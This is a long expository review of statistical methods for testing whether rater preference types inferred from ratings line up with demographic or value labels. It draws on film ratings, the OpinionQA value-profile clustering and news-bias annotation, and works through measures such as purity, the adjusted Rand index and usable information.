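# Do preference types learned from ratings match demographic or value groups?

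## Preference types, group labels and how a match is measured

People who judge the same texts or chatbot answers often disagree, and part of the disagreement has a pattern. For example, some people consistently prefer short, blunt answers, while others prefer long, careful ones. A rater here is anyone whose judgements of texts, answers or policies are part of a dataset (many papers say "annotator"). A latent preference type is a class of raters who judge alike, which a statistical model can infer from their ratings, not from anything they report about themselves. A cluster is the set of raters that an algorithm groups together, which may or may not capture a real type.

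Many of the same datasets also record facts about the raters. A group label is a recorded category such as age band, gender, ethnicity, country or political affiliation. Stated values are what raters say, in a questionnaire or in free text, about their principles, their moral concerns or how they want AI systems to behave. Preference types might match group labels; for example, the people who like blunt answers might be mostly young or mostly American. Whether they match matters because developers train chatbots and content filters on people's ratings, and one way to make a panel of raters representative is to balance its labels. A panel with the right mix of ages and countries will also have roughly the right mix of preferences if types match labels, but not necessarily otherwise.

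### How a model finds types

*Predicting Human Preferences Using the Block Structure of Complex Social Networks* (Guimerà, Llorente and colleagues, 2012) applies a stochastic block model, which sociologists developed to describe social networks, to film ratings. The model sorts people and films into groups at the same time, and assumes that the chance of a given rating depends only on the person's group and the film's group. In a good sorting, people in the same group give nearly the same rating to films in the same group. If three people have given two stars to every film they have seen from a certain set, and one of them has yet to see a film in that set, the model predicts two stars. Many sortings explain the same data fairly well, so the method averages over them and gives more weight to the better ones. It uses only the ratings to form the groups, not age or gender, though the groups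 may still line up with these.

Recent work on chatbots makes a similar assumption about pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to produce answers that people prefer, and it relies on a reward function, a formula that gives each answer a score. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of human types, each with its own reward function, and estimates a new person's function from a small number of that person's choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

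P(rater prefers answer 1 to answer 0) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores that the reward function of the rater's type gives the two answers. The rater is equally likely to choose either answer when the scores are equal, and chooses the higher-scoring one 80% of the time when the scores differ by about 1.4.

The number of types found depends partly on the model. In *Accurate and scalable social recommendation using mixed-membership stochastic block models*, Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and colleagues (2018) let each person belong to several groups in different proportions. Their model predicted film ratings as accurately with ten groups as a model that put each person in a single group did with around fifty. The number of clusters is therefore not a reliable count of the kinds of people in the data.

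### Three questions and a worked example

Asking whether types "match" groups runs together three questions:

- Do the clusters and the labels coincide, in the sense of putting the same people together?
- Which of them better predicts a held-out rating, meaning a rating that researchers keep from the model during fitting and use to test it?
- What does a cluster mean? What do its members share that makes them rate alike?

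Suppose 200 raters choose between an answer A and an answer B on many questions. A-type raters choose A 80% of the time, whatever the question, and B-type raters choose it 20% of the time. The raters also belong to two groups of 100. Group 1 has 70 A-type raters and 30 B-type raters, and group 2 has 30 A-type raters and 70 B-type raters. Group 1 therefore chooses A 62% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), and group 2 chooses it 38% of the time.

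Types and groups only partly overlap here. A forecaster with no information about the rater gets 50% of the answers right. Guessing the majority answer of the rater's group gets 62% right, and guessing the majority answer of the rater's type gets 80% right.

The overlap between types and groups is a different measure from how much the types help prediction. If the types were much weaker, choosing A 52% and 48% of the time, their overlap with the groups would be the same, but knowing someone's type would barely help predict their answers. If the types stayed strong and 95% of each group shared a type, the group label alone would predict 77% of the answers correctly, and inferring types from ratings would hardly be worth the effort.

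Neither kind of result shows what the A type is. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, warn against treating recorded labels as the true groups an algorithm should recover. They write mainly about networks, but their reasoning also applies to raters. Their example is a karate club of 34 members that split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers routinely grade algorithms by whether they recover these factions, but under a standard block model, the best division of the club into two groups separates leaders from followers. That division is sensible too, although it differs from the recorded one.

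Peel and his co-authors give four possible explanations for clusters that fail to match a label. The label may be unrelated to the structure in the data. The label and the clusters may capture different things, both real. There may be no clusters, or too little data to detect them. Or the algorithm may have performed badly. A mismatch alone does not show which explanation is right. The film ratings probably contain an example of the second. Godoy-Lorite and colleagues found one group that gave most films five stars and another that often gave one star. The difference between them may have less to do with taste in films than with rating strictness, a rater's general tendency to call items bad (or harmful, or offensive) whatever the item.

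### Measuring the match

Purity is the simplest measure of how closely clusters match labels. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering*, a textbook section, defines it as the share of all people who carry the most common label in their cluster. In the worked example, the A type contains 70 people from group 1 and the B type contains 70 from group 2, so purity is 140/200, or 70%.

A purity of 70% is hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the whole pool. In the example, each group makes up half of the raters, so random clusters would score about 50%, and 70% is a real but moderate improvement. If 90% of the raters came from one country, any clustering would have a purity of at least 90% on country. According to the textbook, bad clusterings have a purity close to 0, but that can only happen when there are many labels and none is common. Purity also rises with the number of clusters,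 and reaches 100% when each rater has their own cluster.

The adjusted Rand index deals with chance directly. Chacón (2019), in *A close-up comparison of the misclassification error distance and the adjusted Rand index*, explains it by way of pairs. Two ways of grouping the same people agree on a pair if both put the pair together or both keep it apart, and the plain Rand index is the share of all pairs on which they agree. Since unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, the adjusted index subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

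adjusted Rand index = (Rand index − expected Rand index) / (1 − expected Rand index)

The adjusted index averages 0 for unrelated groupings and is 1 for identical ones. The 200 raters in the example form 19,900 pairs. Types and groups match on 11,500 of these pairs, a share of 0.578, compared with 0.500 expected by chance. The adjusted index is therefore about 0.16.

A value of 0.16 is hard to interpret. Chacón concedes that the index loses its plain meaning when adjusted, and that it isn't easy to say what a value of 0.78 means, or whether 0.82 in one comparison means closer agreement than 0.73 in another. Two examples help a little. An algorithm that misplaces three of 150 iris flowers when sorting them into three species scores 0.94. In the worked example, which scores 0.16, 60 of the 200 raters would have to change sides for types and groups to coincide.

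The index also falls when clusters subdivide a group. Suppose each group of 100 split into five clusters of 20. Every cluster would contain members of only one group, so purity would be 100%, but the adjusted Rand index would be only 0.19. A low value in a study with ten clusters and two genders is therefore weak evidence that gender is irrelevant. Where groups differ greatly in size, the index mostly reflects agreement on the large ones, so a small minority with very distinctive ratings has little effect on it.

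Some studies use averages instead of clusters and measure how much a label matters by the share of rater variance it explains. Rater variance is the variation between raters in how high or low they rate overall. A multilevel model separates it from the variation between items. In the example, each rater's rate of choosing A lies 30 percentage points from the overall average of 50%, while the group averages lie 12 points from it. Variance is based on squared distances, so the label explains 12²/30², or 16%, of the rater variance.

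It helps to check which variance a paper means. Single answers vary even within one rater, because nobody in the example always chooses the same way. The type explains 36% of the variance in single answers, and the group label explains less than 6%. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) cites an estimate that demographic attributes account for roughly 8% of the variance in annotations of sexism. If that is a share of all the variance in single annotations, as the wording suggests, it is less negligible than it sounds, because the group label in the example explains an even smaller share and still separates the two groups by 24 percentage points.

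The same paper clustered raters who had judged whether tweets were sexist. It tested gender, age, ethnicity, education and country one at a time and found no significant association between any of them and cluster. The pool had 174 men and 174 women, and every cluster was split almost evenly between them. A 70-to-30 split would have been easy to detect in a pool of that size, so the lack of a link is informative for gender. The tests did not cover combinations of these variables.

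For prediction, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, offer a measure that puts labels and ratings on one scale. They train one model to predict ratings from the item alone and another from the item plus some information about the rater. They then test both on held-out ratings. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rating the person actually chose, averaged over the test ratings. Usable information is how much that error falls:

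usable information = error without rater information − error with rater information

They apply this to demographic labels, past ratings and value profiles, which are short texts in which a language model describes the values that seem to explain a person's past ratings. The word "usable" fits because the result depends on the model, and a weak model may miss information that is there.

In the worked example, the error without rater information is 1 bit per answer. The group label lowers it by 0.04 bits and the type by 0.28. The label looks worse by this measure than by accuracy. It raises accuracy by 12 percentage points, which is 40% of the type's 30-point gain, but it provides only about 15% as much usable information, because a forecast of 62% is barely more confident than a coin toss. Two papers could therefore give quite different impressions of the same data if one reported accuracy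 and the other reported bits.

### The ecological fallacy

The standard warning against inferring things about individuals from group averages comes from the sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper, *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Using the 1930 US census, Robinson found a correlation of 0.203 between being Black and being illiterate among people aged ten and over. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine census divisions.

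For foreign birth, the correlation even changed sign. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation across persons was positive, at 0.118. Across the nine divisions it was −0.619, meaning that places with more immigrants generally had less illiteracy. Both can be true if immigrants tended to settle where the native-born could read. A division's totals show how many residents were foreign-born and how many were illiterate, but not how many were both. Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot substitute for correlations between persons.

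The ecological fallacy is to infer an individual's behaviour from the average of that individual's group. In the worked example, group 1 chooses A 62% of the time on average, but seventy of its members choose A 80% of the time and the other thirty choose it 20% of the time. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the average that a typical member mildly favours A, since no member has that preference.

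Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, apply this point to text raters. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this need not be true of each one. They add that group attributes can still help as base rates, which is surely right. A is the best guess for an unknown member of group 1, provided that the 38% chance of error is stated with it. The opposite mistake is to conclude from a weak overlap between clusters and groups that the groups do not differ, when in the example they differ by 24 points.

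### Raters in the wrong type

The example so far treats each rater's true type as known, but real studies only have an estimate of it. *Relating latent class membership to external variables*, an overview of statistical methods, describes a common three-step procedure. Researchers fit the types, assign each person to the type that is most probable given their answers, and compare the assigned types with outside variables such as age. The classical version of the last step does not account for errors in the assignments.

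Assigning raters to the wrong type makes matches look weaker than they are. *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* reports a proof by Bolck and colleagues that the link between assigned types and an outside variable, measured in log-odds, is always smaller than the link with the true types. If 20% of the raters of each type in the example are put in the wrong cluster, the A cluster holds 62 people from group 1 and 38 from group 2. Although the people have not changed, the adjusted Rand index drops from 0.16 to about 0.05, and the accuracy of prediction by type drops from 80% to 68%.

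An error rate of 20% is plausible, because a model has that rate if it sees only one past answer per rater and puts everyone who chose A into the A type. With a majority vote over three past answers, the error rate is about 10%, and with five it is 6%.

| Information about the rater | Correct predictions | Usable information (bits per answer) | Adjusted Rand index, clusters against groups |
|---|---|---|---|
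| None | 50% | 0 | – |
| Group label | 62% | 0.04 | – |
| Type guessed from one past answer | 68% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Type guessed from three past answers | 74% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Type guessed from five past answers | 77% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| True type | 80% | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Sparse ratings can therefore hide a real match, and datasets with many raters often have only a few ratings from each. Errors that fall unevenly could also create a false match. If one group of raters happened to see different items from another, a model that doesn't account for this might sort people by what they saw, and the clusters would then match the groups even if their preferences were the same.

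### New raters and familiar ones

Assigning a person to a preference type requires some of their own ratings, which a group label doesn't. Comparisons that overlook this difference can unfairly favor either types or labels, and their results depend a good deal on which raters the test uses.

The model cannot infer a type for a new rater who has not rated anything. It can use either the pool average or a group label, and in the example the label does better, at 62% compared with 50%. A service faces this situation when it knows only a newcomer's country and age.

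For a new rater with a few ratings, predictions can use both the group label and those ratings. In the example, a single past answer predicts the next one with 68% accuracy, compared with 62% for the label. Combining them helps somewhat. A member of group 1 who chose A on the one known question has a 90% probability of belonging to the A type, and one who chose B has a 37% probability. In both cases the best guess about the next answer is to repeat the known one, so accuracy stays at 68%, but the probabilities are better and usable information rises from 0.10 to 0.12 bits. With more past answers, the label's contribution shrinks towards zero because the example assumes that people of the same type behave identically in both groups, which may not hold for real groups. Sorensen and colleagues test on new raters with some known ratings. They train on half of the raters and use some of each remaining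 rater's own ratings to place that rater in a cluster.

The most favourable test for types uses raters the model saw in training. The model has many of their ratings, has partly shaped its types around them, and only has to predict their remaining ratings. Good results on this test are therefore weak evidence that the types would work for new raters.

In every condition, the rating being predicted must not be used to assign the rater to a group. Otherwise, sorting people by a single answer and then predicting that same answer would succeed 100% of the time.

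### An early case: film ratings

Researchers studied this question in film recommendation well before anyone trained chatbots on ratings. Guimerà and colleagues used MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 ratings on a five-star scale by 943 people on 1,682 films, collected in 1997 and 1998. The dataset also records age and gender, but their block model did not use them. Afterwards they checked how often the model put two people in the same group. Pairs who almost surely belonged together had the same gender 83% of the time, compared with 58% for pairs who were very unlikely to belong together.

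The lower figure is what chance would produce. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) reports a pool of 670 men and 273 women, so two people drawn from it at random share a gender 59% of the time. Knowing that two people are in different groups therefore barely helps predict whether they share a gender, but knowing that they are firmly in the same group helps a good deal. For 83% of the pairs within a group to share a gender, about 91% of the group must be one gender, whereas the whole pool is 71% male. That is a substantial match, but it covers only the pairs that the model classified with near certainty, and it cannot be converted into an adjusted Rand index for everyone.

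The researchers held out 20,000 ratings at a time, and the block model predicted them more accurately than the leading recommendation algorithms of the day. Those algorithms also worked from ratings, and none used age or gender, so the study did not test whether preference types predict ratings better than group labels do. The researchers also split the data by rating rather than by person, so the model had already seen other ratings from nearly everyone in the test.

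The same paper also simulates ratings that depend partly on an item's quality and partly on each group's tastes. When quality dominated, predicting the item's average rating worked about as well as any other method. This suggests that when raters mostly agree, there is little variation for preference types or group labels to explain.

In their mixed-membership study, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues analysed the same 943 people and found weaker associations with the labels. They compared people's profiles, meaning the proportions in which each person belonged to the ten groups. Pairs of men had more similar profiles on average than pairs of women or mixed pairs. Similarity also declined with age, but the correlations were tiny, at −0.078 for pairs of women, −0.020 for pairs of men and −0.016 for mixed pairs. All three were highly significant, mostly because 943 people form so many pairs. Each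 person also appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the significance is probably overstated.

For newcomers with no ratings, the model used the average profile of everyone else, so a woman of 20 and a man of 50 would have received identical predictions. This approach was more accurate than matrix factorization, then a standard method, in every dataset tested, although the difference was not significant in one. Godoy-Lorite and her co-authors suggested adding age and gender to the model as a possible extension, which would have given these labels their best chance to help.

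## Political opinion surveys: types that recover ideology

The film studies compared preference types with age and gender, which are only loosely related to taste in films. Preference types should be most likely to match recorded groups in political surveys, because these surveys usually ask respondents for their party and ideology, and many of the other questions are about issues that divide the parties.

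Sorensen and colleagues looked for a match between preference types and demographic or value groups in OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to American opinion surveys. They used about 10,000 respondents and 77 questions with two to six possible answers each, for a total of 731,000 answers. Each respondent counts as a rater and each answer as a rating. The data also include eleven facts about each person (region, sex, education, citizenship, marital status, income, race, religion, religious attendance, party and political ideology), but not age.

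### From answers to a profile and back

The method uses two language models. An encoder reads some of a person's answers and writes a value profile. A decoder reads the profile and another question, and estimates how likely the person is to choose each possible answer. If the estimates are good, the profile must have captured something about the person that applies across questions.

Sorensen and his co-authors instructed the encoder to write a bulleted list of values or beliefs that the person may hold. They allowed it to speculate and asked for general beliefs instead of details tied to particular questions. One OpinionQA profile describes someone who is somewhat nationalistic, hesitant about uncontrolled immigration, sceptical of government efficiency, "leaning conservative" and attached to traditional institutions. The researchers tried three Google models as encoders: Gemma 2 in two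 sizes (9 and 27 billion parameters) and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They did not train any of them for the task, partly to keep the profiles readable.

Only the decoder, the smaller Gemma 2 model, learns from the survey data. Each training example contains a profile, a question and the person's real answer, and training raises the probability that the decoder gives to that answer. For comparison, the researchers trained other decoders that were given the person's group labels, up to 32 of their past answers, or no information about them. Each decoder went through the training data only once, which helps keep its probabilities well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

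The researchers trained on a random half of the respondents and tested on the other half, and repeated this with five different random splits. They used some of each person's answers to write the profile and had the decoder predict the rest. The number used for the profile varied at random from two to all but two, so a profile draws on a little under forty answers on average. Everyone answered the same 77 questions, so the test questions also appeared in training. Good results therefore show that the method works for new respondents, but not that it would work for new questions.

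The measure of success is usable information, the fall in prediction error when the decoder receives information about the person. The definition uses the lowest error that a given family of models can reach in each case, which the researchers estimate with the trained decoder's error. They use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. On OpinionQA, the error is 0.987 nats when the decoder gets no information about the person and 0.859 when it gets all eleven labels, so the labels carry 0.128 nats of usable information. With the labels, the geometric mean of the probability that the decoder gives to the person's real answer rises from 37% to 42%.

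The result depends heavily on the decoder's training. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a dissertation that includes the same study, Sorensen (2025) also gave the profiles to the chat version of Gemma 2 without training it on the survey. The chat model's error was 1.97 nats, about twice that of the trained decoder with no information about the person. The chat model got about half of the answers right but was far too confident in its wrong answers.

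### Choosing a few profiles for everyone

A separate profile for each person does not yet sort people into types. To do that, Sorensen and colleagues look for a small set of profiles that can stand in for everybody's:

1. They draw 100 profiles at random as candidates.
2. The decoder forecasts the answers to every question under every candidate profile. With 77 questions this takes 7,700 forecasts.
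3. For each training respondent and each candidate, the algorithm adds up the errors on the answers set aside for fitting.
4. It then looks for the two, four or eight candidates that give the lowest total error when each respondent goes to whichever of them predicts that respondent best.

The error for respondent r under profile v is L(r, v) = −Σ log P(answer | question, v), summed over r's known answers. The algorithm searches for the set of profiles C that minimises the total error across respondents, counting for each respondent only the smallest L(r, v) among the profiles v in C.

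Suppose someone has answered three questions. Under profile A, the decoder gave their actual answers probabilities of 80%, 60% and 70%, compared with 30%, 50% and 40% under profile B. The errors add up to 1.09 nats for A and 2.81 for B, so this person is assigned to A.

There are 4,950 ways to choose two profiles out of 100, but about 186 billion ways to choose eight, so the algorithm does not try every set. It starts from an initial set and goes through the profiles one by one, replacing each with the candidate that lowers the total error most while the others stay fixed. It stops when no single swap lowers the error further, so the final set may not be the best possible one.

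The researchers then train a new decoder whose only input is the profile of each person's cluster. They assign each new respondent to the cluster that best predicts that person's known answers, and the decoder predicts the rest. The assignment doesn't use the answers to be predicted, and group labels are not used at any stage. Because the researchers choose the number of clusters, whether a run ends with two or eight is not a finding about Americans.

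### What the clusters recovered

| Information about the respondent | Correct predictions | Usable information (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0 |
| Sex | 52.1% | 0.002 |
| Race | 52.5% | 0.004 |
| Religion | 53.7% | 0.022 |
| Party | 57.1% | 0.069 |
| Ideology | 59.2% | 0.091 |
| All eleven labels | 61.0% | 0.128 |
| One of two clusters | 59.3% | 0.088 |
| One of four clusters | 60.1% | 0.109 |
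| One of eight clusters | 60.8% | 0.121 |
| Own value profile (written by Gemini) | 60.3% | 0.117 |
| Up to 4 past answers | 58.0% | 0.081 |
| Up to 8 past answers | 60.0% | 0.117 |
| Up to 16 past answers | 61.4% | 0.143 |
| Up to 32 past answers | 62.3% | 0.158 |
| Own value profile and all eleven labels | 62.4% | 0.158 |

The researchers use the 0.158 nats gained from up to 32 past answers as their measure of how much there is to know about a person. Two clusters keep more than half of that information. The paper's text gives the share as 51%, but its detailed results give 56% (0.088 / 0.158), as does Sorensen's dissertation. The comparison slightly favors the clusters, because the algorithm could use up to 75 of a person's answers to assign them to a cluster, while the decoder used to calculate the 0.158 nats received at most 32.

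Eight clusters do about as well as a separate profile for each person. This is a little surprising, since an individual profile should fit a person better than one shared with a thousand others. It is probably because some individual profiles are based on only a handful of answers, whereas the shared ones were selected for how well they predicted thousands of people. People's raw answers still carry more information than either their cluster or their profile, so both lose some of the differences between people.

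A small number of clusters does not work this well on all data. Sorensen and his co-authors ran the same algorithm on ValuePrism, a dataset of moral judgements in which each "rater" is one of about 4,500 values, rights and duties. Two clusters kept none of the usable information, and eight kept 23%. The algorithm evidently can't summarize every kind of disagreement with two clusters, so its success on OpinionQA reflects something about American political opinion.

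One cluster consists almost exclusively of self-described conservatives, and another consists mostly of self-described liberals, although neither the encoder nor the clustering algorithm was given anyone's ideology. The paper shows this in a chart but does not report a measure of agreement such as the adjusted Rand index. This omission matters because a cluster can be almost purely conservative and still contain only a minority of all conservatives.

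The prediction figures give a rough estimate of how much profiles and labels overlap. Profiles alone provide 0.117 nats of information about a person's answers, and labels alone provide 0.128. If the two carried entirely separate information, together they would provide about 0.245 nats. They provide 0.158, which suggests that they share about 0.087, or roughly three quarters of what a profile reveals. The estimate is crude because each figure comes from a separately trained decoder, but it is consistent with a strong match between the two.

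The preference types here match politics and, to a lesser degree, religion. Sex, education, income, race, marital status, region and citizenship each yield 0.004 nats or less. The paper also tests a set of "identity" labels together, which yields 0.015 nats, and a set of "value" labels, presumably politics and religion, which yields 0.106. Saying that the types match demographic groups in general would therefore be misleading. A survey panel with the right mix of regions, sexes, races and incomes could still lean well to one side politically.

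### One label against eleven

According to the paper's abstract, clusters of value profiles explain the variation between raters better than the most predictive demographic groupings. On OpinionQA, this is true of four clusters, which provide 0.109 nats of information, compared with 0.091 for ideology, the best single label. Two clusters provide slightly less than ideology, at 0.088 nats, but the difference is within the margin of error. That is still a good result for two clusters, since ideology has at least four categories. Sorensen claims in a dissertation that the clusters are "far more predictive" than demographic groupings of the same size. That is too strong for OpinionQA, where four clusters beat ideology by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

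All eleven labels together carry 0.128 nats, more than four clusters, eight clusters or the individual profiles. Of the study's five datasets with labels, OpinionQA is the only one where the labels predicted better than the profiles. The researchers report this, but it is easy to miss next to the claim about the best grouping. Beating the best single label is much easier than beating all of them jointly, because the labels add information to one another. For example, two people who both call themselves moderate may well answer differently if one is a Republican and the other a Democrat. The "value" labels alone carry 0.106 nats, which matches four clusters. The OpinionQA results do not show that types inferred from answers predict better than what a survey already records about people.

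Still, the clusters may well be more useful than the labels for understanding the main divisions in a population, as opposed to predicting answers. Eleven labels, even with only two categories each, would form more than 2,000 combinations, most of which would contain very few people. The eight clusters carry almost as much information (0.121 nats), and each has a short description that anyone can read.

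Assigning someone to a cluster, however, took just under forty answers on average, whereas ideology takes one question. In the table, a person's ideology carries more information than four past answers but less than eight, and all eleven labels together carry more than eight but less than sixteen. A survey with room for only a few questions would therefore do better to ask about ideology than to infer a type. A survey with sixteen or more past answers from each person would do better to rely on those answers than on the labels.

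It is unclear whether labels would add anything to a long record of answers, because the study didn't combine the two. Adding labels to value profiles raised usable information considerably, from 0.117 to 0.158 nats. But a profile leaves out part of what the answers contain, and the labels may have only filled that gap.

### Questions that are already political

Clusters of political answers line up with political ideology, which is not very surprising. Judging by the sample profiles in the paper, the survey asked about same-sex marriage, guns, immigration, the size of government, corporate profits, racial equality, free college tuition, and whether diplomacy or military strength is the better way to keep peace. When Americans describe themselves as liberal or conservative, they are largely summing up their views on such matters, so the ideology label is much like one more question added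 to the survey's 77. Sorensen and colleagues count it as a demographic variable, but it has more in common with stated values than with sex or region. They also remark that political affiliation can be expected to predict answers to a political survey.

The clustering algorithm strengthens this dependence on the questions. It minimises the total error over all of a person's known answers, so the topics with the most questions and the sharpest divisions influence the clusters most. Preference types found this way are therefore always relative to the set of questions. If 70 of the 77 questions had been about food, the same 10,000 people would probably have been grouped by their food preferences.

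The study also helps the clusters by randomly splitting each person's answers into known answers and answers to predict. When the decoder has to predict someone's answer about immigration, the known answers will often include another one about immigration. Part of the success may therefore come from people being consistent within a topic, which can be explained without ideology. A stricter test would hold out whole topics, for example by placing people by their views on guns and taxes and then predicting their views on same-sex marriage.

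Two clusters capture more than half of what there is to know about a person because Americans' views on guns, marriage and foreign policy are correlated. If those views were unrelated, two clusters could capture only a small part, even with political questions.

The result was different in the study's other opinion survey, which had British respondents. Party was the most informative single label but provided only 0.009 nats, and clusters made the predictions slightly worse than no information. I would not read much into this contrast on its own, because the decoder probably had too little to learn from. The British data have only 259 people and 3,100 answers, and even people's own past answers provided just 0.042 nats.

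Ideology also mattered little in the same study's hate-speech ratings, where political affiliation carried only 0.001 nats of information. The OpinionQA clusters are therefore poor evidence that people fall into liberal and conservative types regardless of what they are rating.

The survey results are better evidence about the method, because ideology was a known division in this population and the clusters recovered it even though the researchers had withheld it. This makes the same algorithm's result on ratings of chatbot safety more credible, where the clusters cut across every recorded group. If one of those groups had mattered as much as ideology does here, the algorithm would probably have found it.

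### Profiles in a language model's words

A language model writes the profiles, and it may use familiar political categories. Many of the sample profiles for OpinionQA include an explicit guess at the person's ideology, such as "may hold liberal political views". The encoder never saw the ideology label, but it could infer one and include it in the profile. The clusters can only come from the 100 candidate profiles, so if nearly all of these place people on a left-right scale, the clusters will too.

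It is hard to tell from the cluster descriptions how far this happened, because the paper's appendix prints descriptions about tolerance for offensive language under the OpinionQA heading, apparently by mistake. The main text quotes one phrase from the correct descriptions, "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", which is political but doesn't fit neatly on a single ideological scale.

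The strongest reason to think that the wording did not create the match is that the algorithm selects profiles by how well they predict real answers, so it would discard a profile full of political clichés if people's answers did not follow them. The encoder also does fairly well when the true description of a rater is known. In ValuePrism, the true description of each artificial rater carries 0.358 nats of information, and the profile that Gemini inferred from the ratings carries 0.286, or 80% as much. But each of those raters represents a single value, which makes them much easier to describe than a person.

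Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the profiles affect the predictions in the way a reader would expect. For each question, they took the two profiles that led to the most different forecasts and asked Gemini to match each forecast to its profile. Gemini was right 94.8% of the time on OpinionQA, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the decoder responds to the ordinary meaning of the words, but not that the words describe the person correctly. The researchers acknowledge that several different sets of values could explain the same answers, in which case the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

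Other research suggests that language models can misjudge what different groups value. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated men higher than women on conformity and tradition, while data from real people showed minimal gender differences. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was inferring values from group membership, whereas the encoder infers a person's values from their answers. A similar bias could still lead an encoder to infer a whole conservative or liberal outlook from two or three typical answers.

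One remedy is to limit what the model can write. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) build value descriptions from survey answers on a set of core cultural dimensions, and treat sociodemographic traits as only indirect proxies for the values behind people's responses. Fixed dimensions leave less room for political stereotypes, but they can't capture differences between people that fall outside them.

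A more direct check would be to cluster raters without the language model's descriptions. Sorensen and his co-authors point out that their algorithm could use sets of past answers as candidates instead of written profiles. If the resulting clusters separated liberals from conservatives just as sharply, the encoder's vocabulary could not be the cause. The check would matter even more for the datasets where clusters match no recorded group. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about political ideology, and an encoder that describes ideology well may still miss types of rater that have no common name.

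## News bias and policy choices: partial traces of political leaning

OpinionQA came close to asking people for their politics. Other rating tasks touch on politics less directly, such as judging whether a news sentence is biased or choosing which of two policy proposals should come first. Political leaning still shows in these ratings, but more weakly. A model can detect someone's leaning without predicting that person's next choice any better.

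### Clusters of news ratings

*Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) was an early attempt to find groups from rating behaviour alone and then check who was in them. It used two datasets. In the first, *MBIC* (Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues, 2021), 784 crowd workers marked 1,700 sentences from news outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC as biased or unbiased. Each sentence had ten raters, and the dataset records the raters' backgrounds. In the second, 398 crowd workers classified sentences about global warming. Both pools leaned left. The media-bias raters were 44% left-leaning, 29% centrist and 27% right-leaning, and the climate raters were 46% Democrats, 29% independents and 21% Republicans.

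The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads a sentence along with an identifier for each rater, and learns to predict how each rater labelled it. It never receives the raters' politics, education or age.
2. For each pair of a rater and a sentence, the researchers extract the model's final internal representation, a long list of numbers from which it makes its prediction.
3. They compress each list to two numbers, which places every rating on a flat map, and an algorithm groups nearby points into clusters.
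4. Only then do they look up the politics and education of the raters behind each cluster.

Vitsakis and his co-authors compared six model designs, three clustering algorithms, and two ways of compressing the lists, along with no compression. The combination they judged best divided the media-bias ratings into 19 clusters, the most their search allowed. They called a cluster "prototypical" if its make-up differed from that of the whole pool by at least ten percentage points. Of the 19 clusters, 7 (36.8%) were prototypical in politics and 4 (21.1%) in education. Of the 15 clusters in the climate data, 6 (40%) were prototypical in politics and 3 (20%) in education.

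In some clusters, the political leanings behind the ratings differed greatly from those of the pool. Left-leaning raters gave 64% of the ratings in one media-bias cluster, and Republicans gave 66% of those in one climate cluster, three times their share of the pool.

### How many clusters would stand out by chance

Vitsakis and colleagues give no chance baseline, so it is unclear how many clusters would have passed the ten-point test if the ratings were unrelated to politics. Ten-point departures would be common if each cluster mostly contained a few people's ratings, but would almost never happen if each mixed ratings from hundreds of raters at random.

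A rough calculation shows how often such differences would arise by chance. Dividing 784 raters evenly among 19 clusters gives about 41 raters per cluster. In a random set of 41 raters from this pool, the left-leaning share would differ from the pool's 44% by more than ten points about 20% of the time. At least one of the three political shares would differ from the pool by that much about a third of the time, which is close to the 36.8% the study found. The chance rate would be higher on the climate data, where each cluster would have only about 27 raters.

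The clusters seem to have partly followed individual raters. The researchers concede that the rater identifiers may have given the model an easier signal to learn than behaviour. On inspection, they found that most clusters from one of the two compression methods had formed around rater identifiers or similarities between sentences. The other method, which they used for their best result, did the same under some settings. One of the alternative clustering algorithms split the media-bias ratings into 862 clusters, more than there were raters. Every cluster passed the test on both politics and education, but tiny clusters pass this test easily, just as they easily reach high purity.

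The 36.8% figure is also the most favourable of many results. With the same model and the other compression method, the clusters were about equally well separated, but only 15% stood out politically. The researchers preferred the version that gave 36.8% partly because its clusters differed more from the pool. A fairer test would keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the political labels among the raters many times, and count how many clusters pass after each shuffle.

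### Clusters of ratings are not clusters of people

Each point on the map is a single rating, so one person's ratings can fall into several clusters. If left-leaning raters gave 64% of the ratings in a cluster, that figure is a share of ratings, not of people. The cluster may capture a common reaction to certain sentences, and the same people may react differently to others. The study gives some evidence of which opinions occur together with which politics, but it does not sort people into types, so an adjusted Rand index between its clusters and the raters' groups cannot be calculated directly.

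The ratings in a cluster don't always agree, either. One media-bias cluster includes opposite ratings of the same sentence about transgender athletes. Its ratings are 37% centrist, 32% left-leaning and 31% right-leaning. The left-leaning share is 12 points below the pool's, enough to pass the test, but the researchers see no strong link between this cluster and the labels.

Disagreement about media bias may also include a lot of noise. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) reports agreement of 0.21 among these raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That leaves plenty of variation for preference types to explain, but some of it may come from raters who were unsure what counts as bias.

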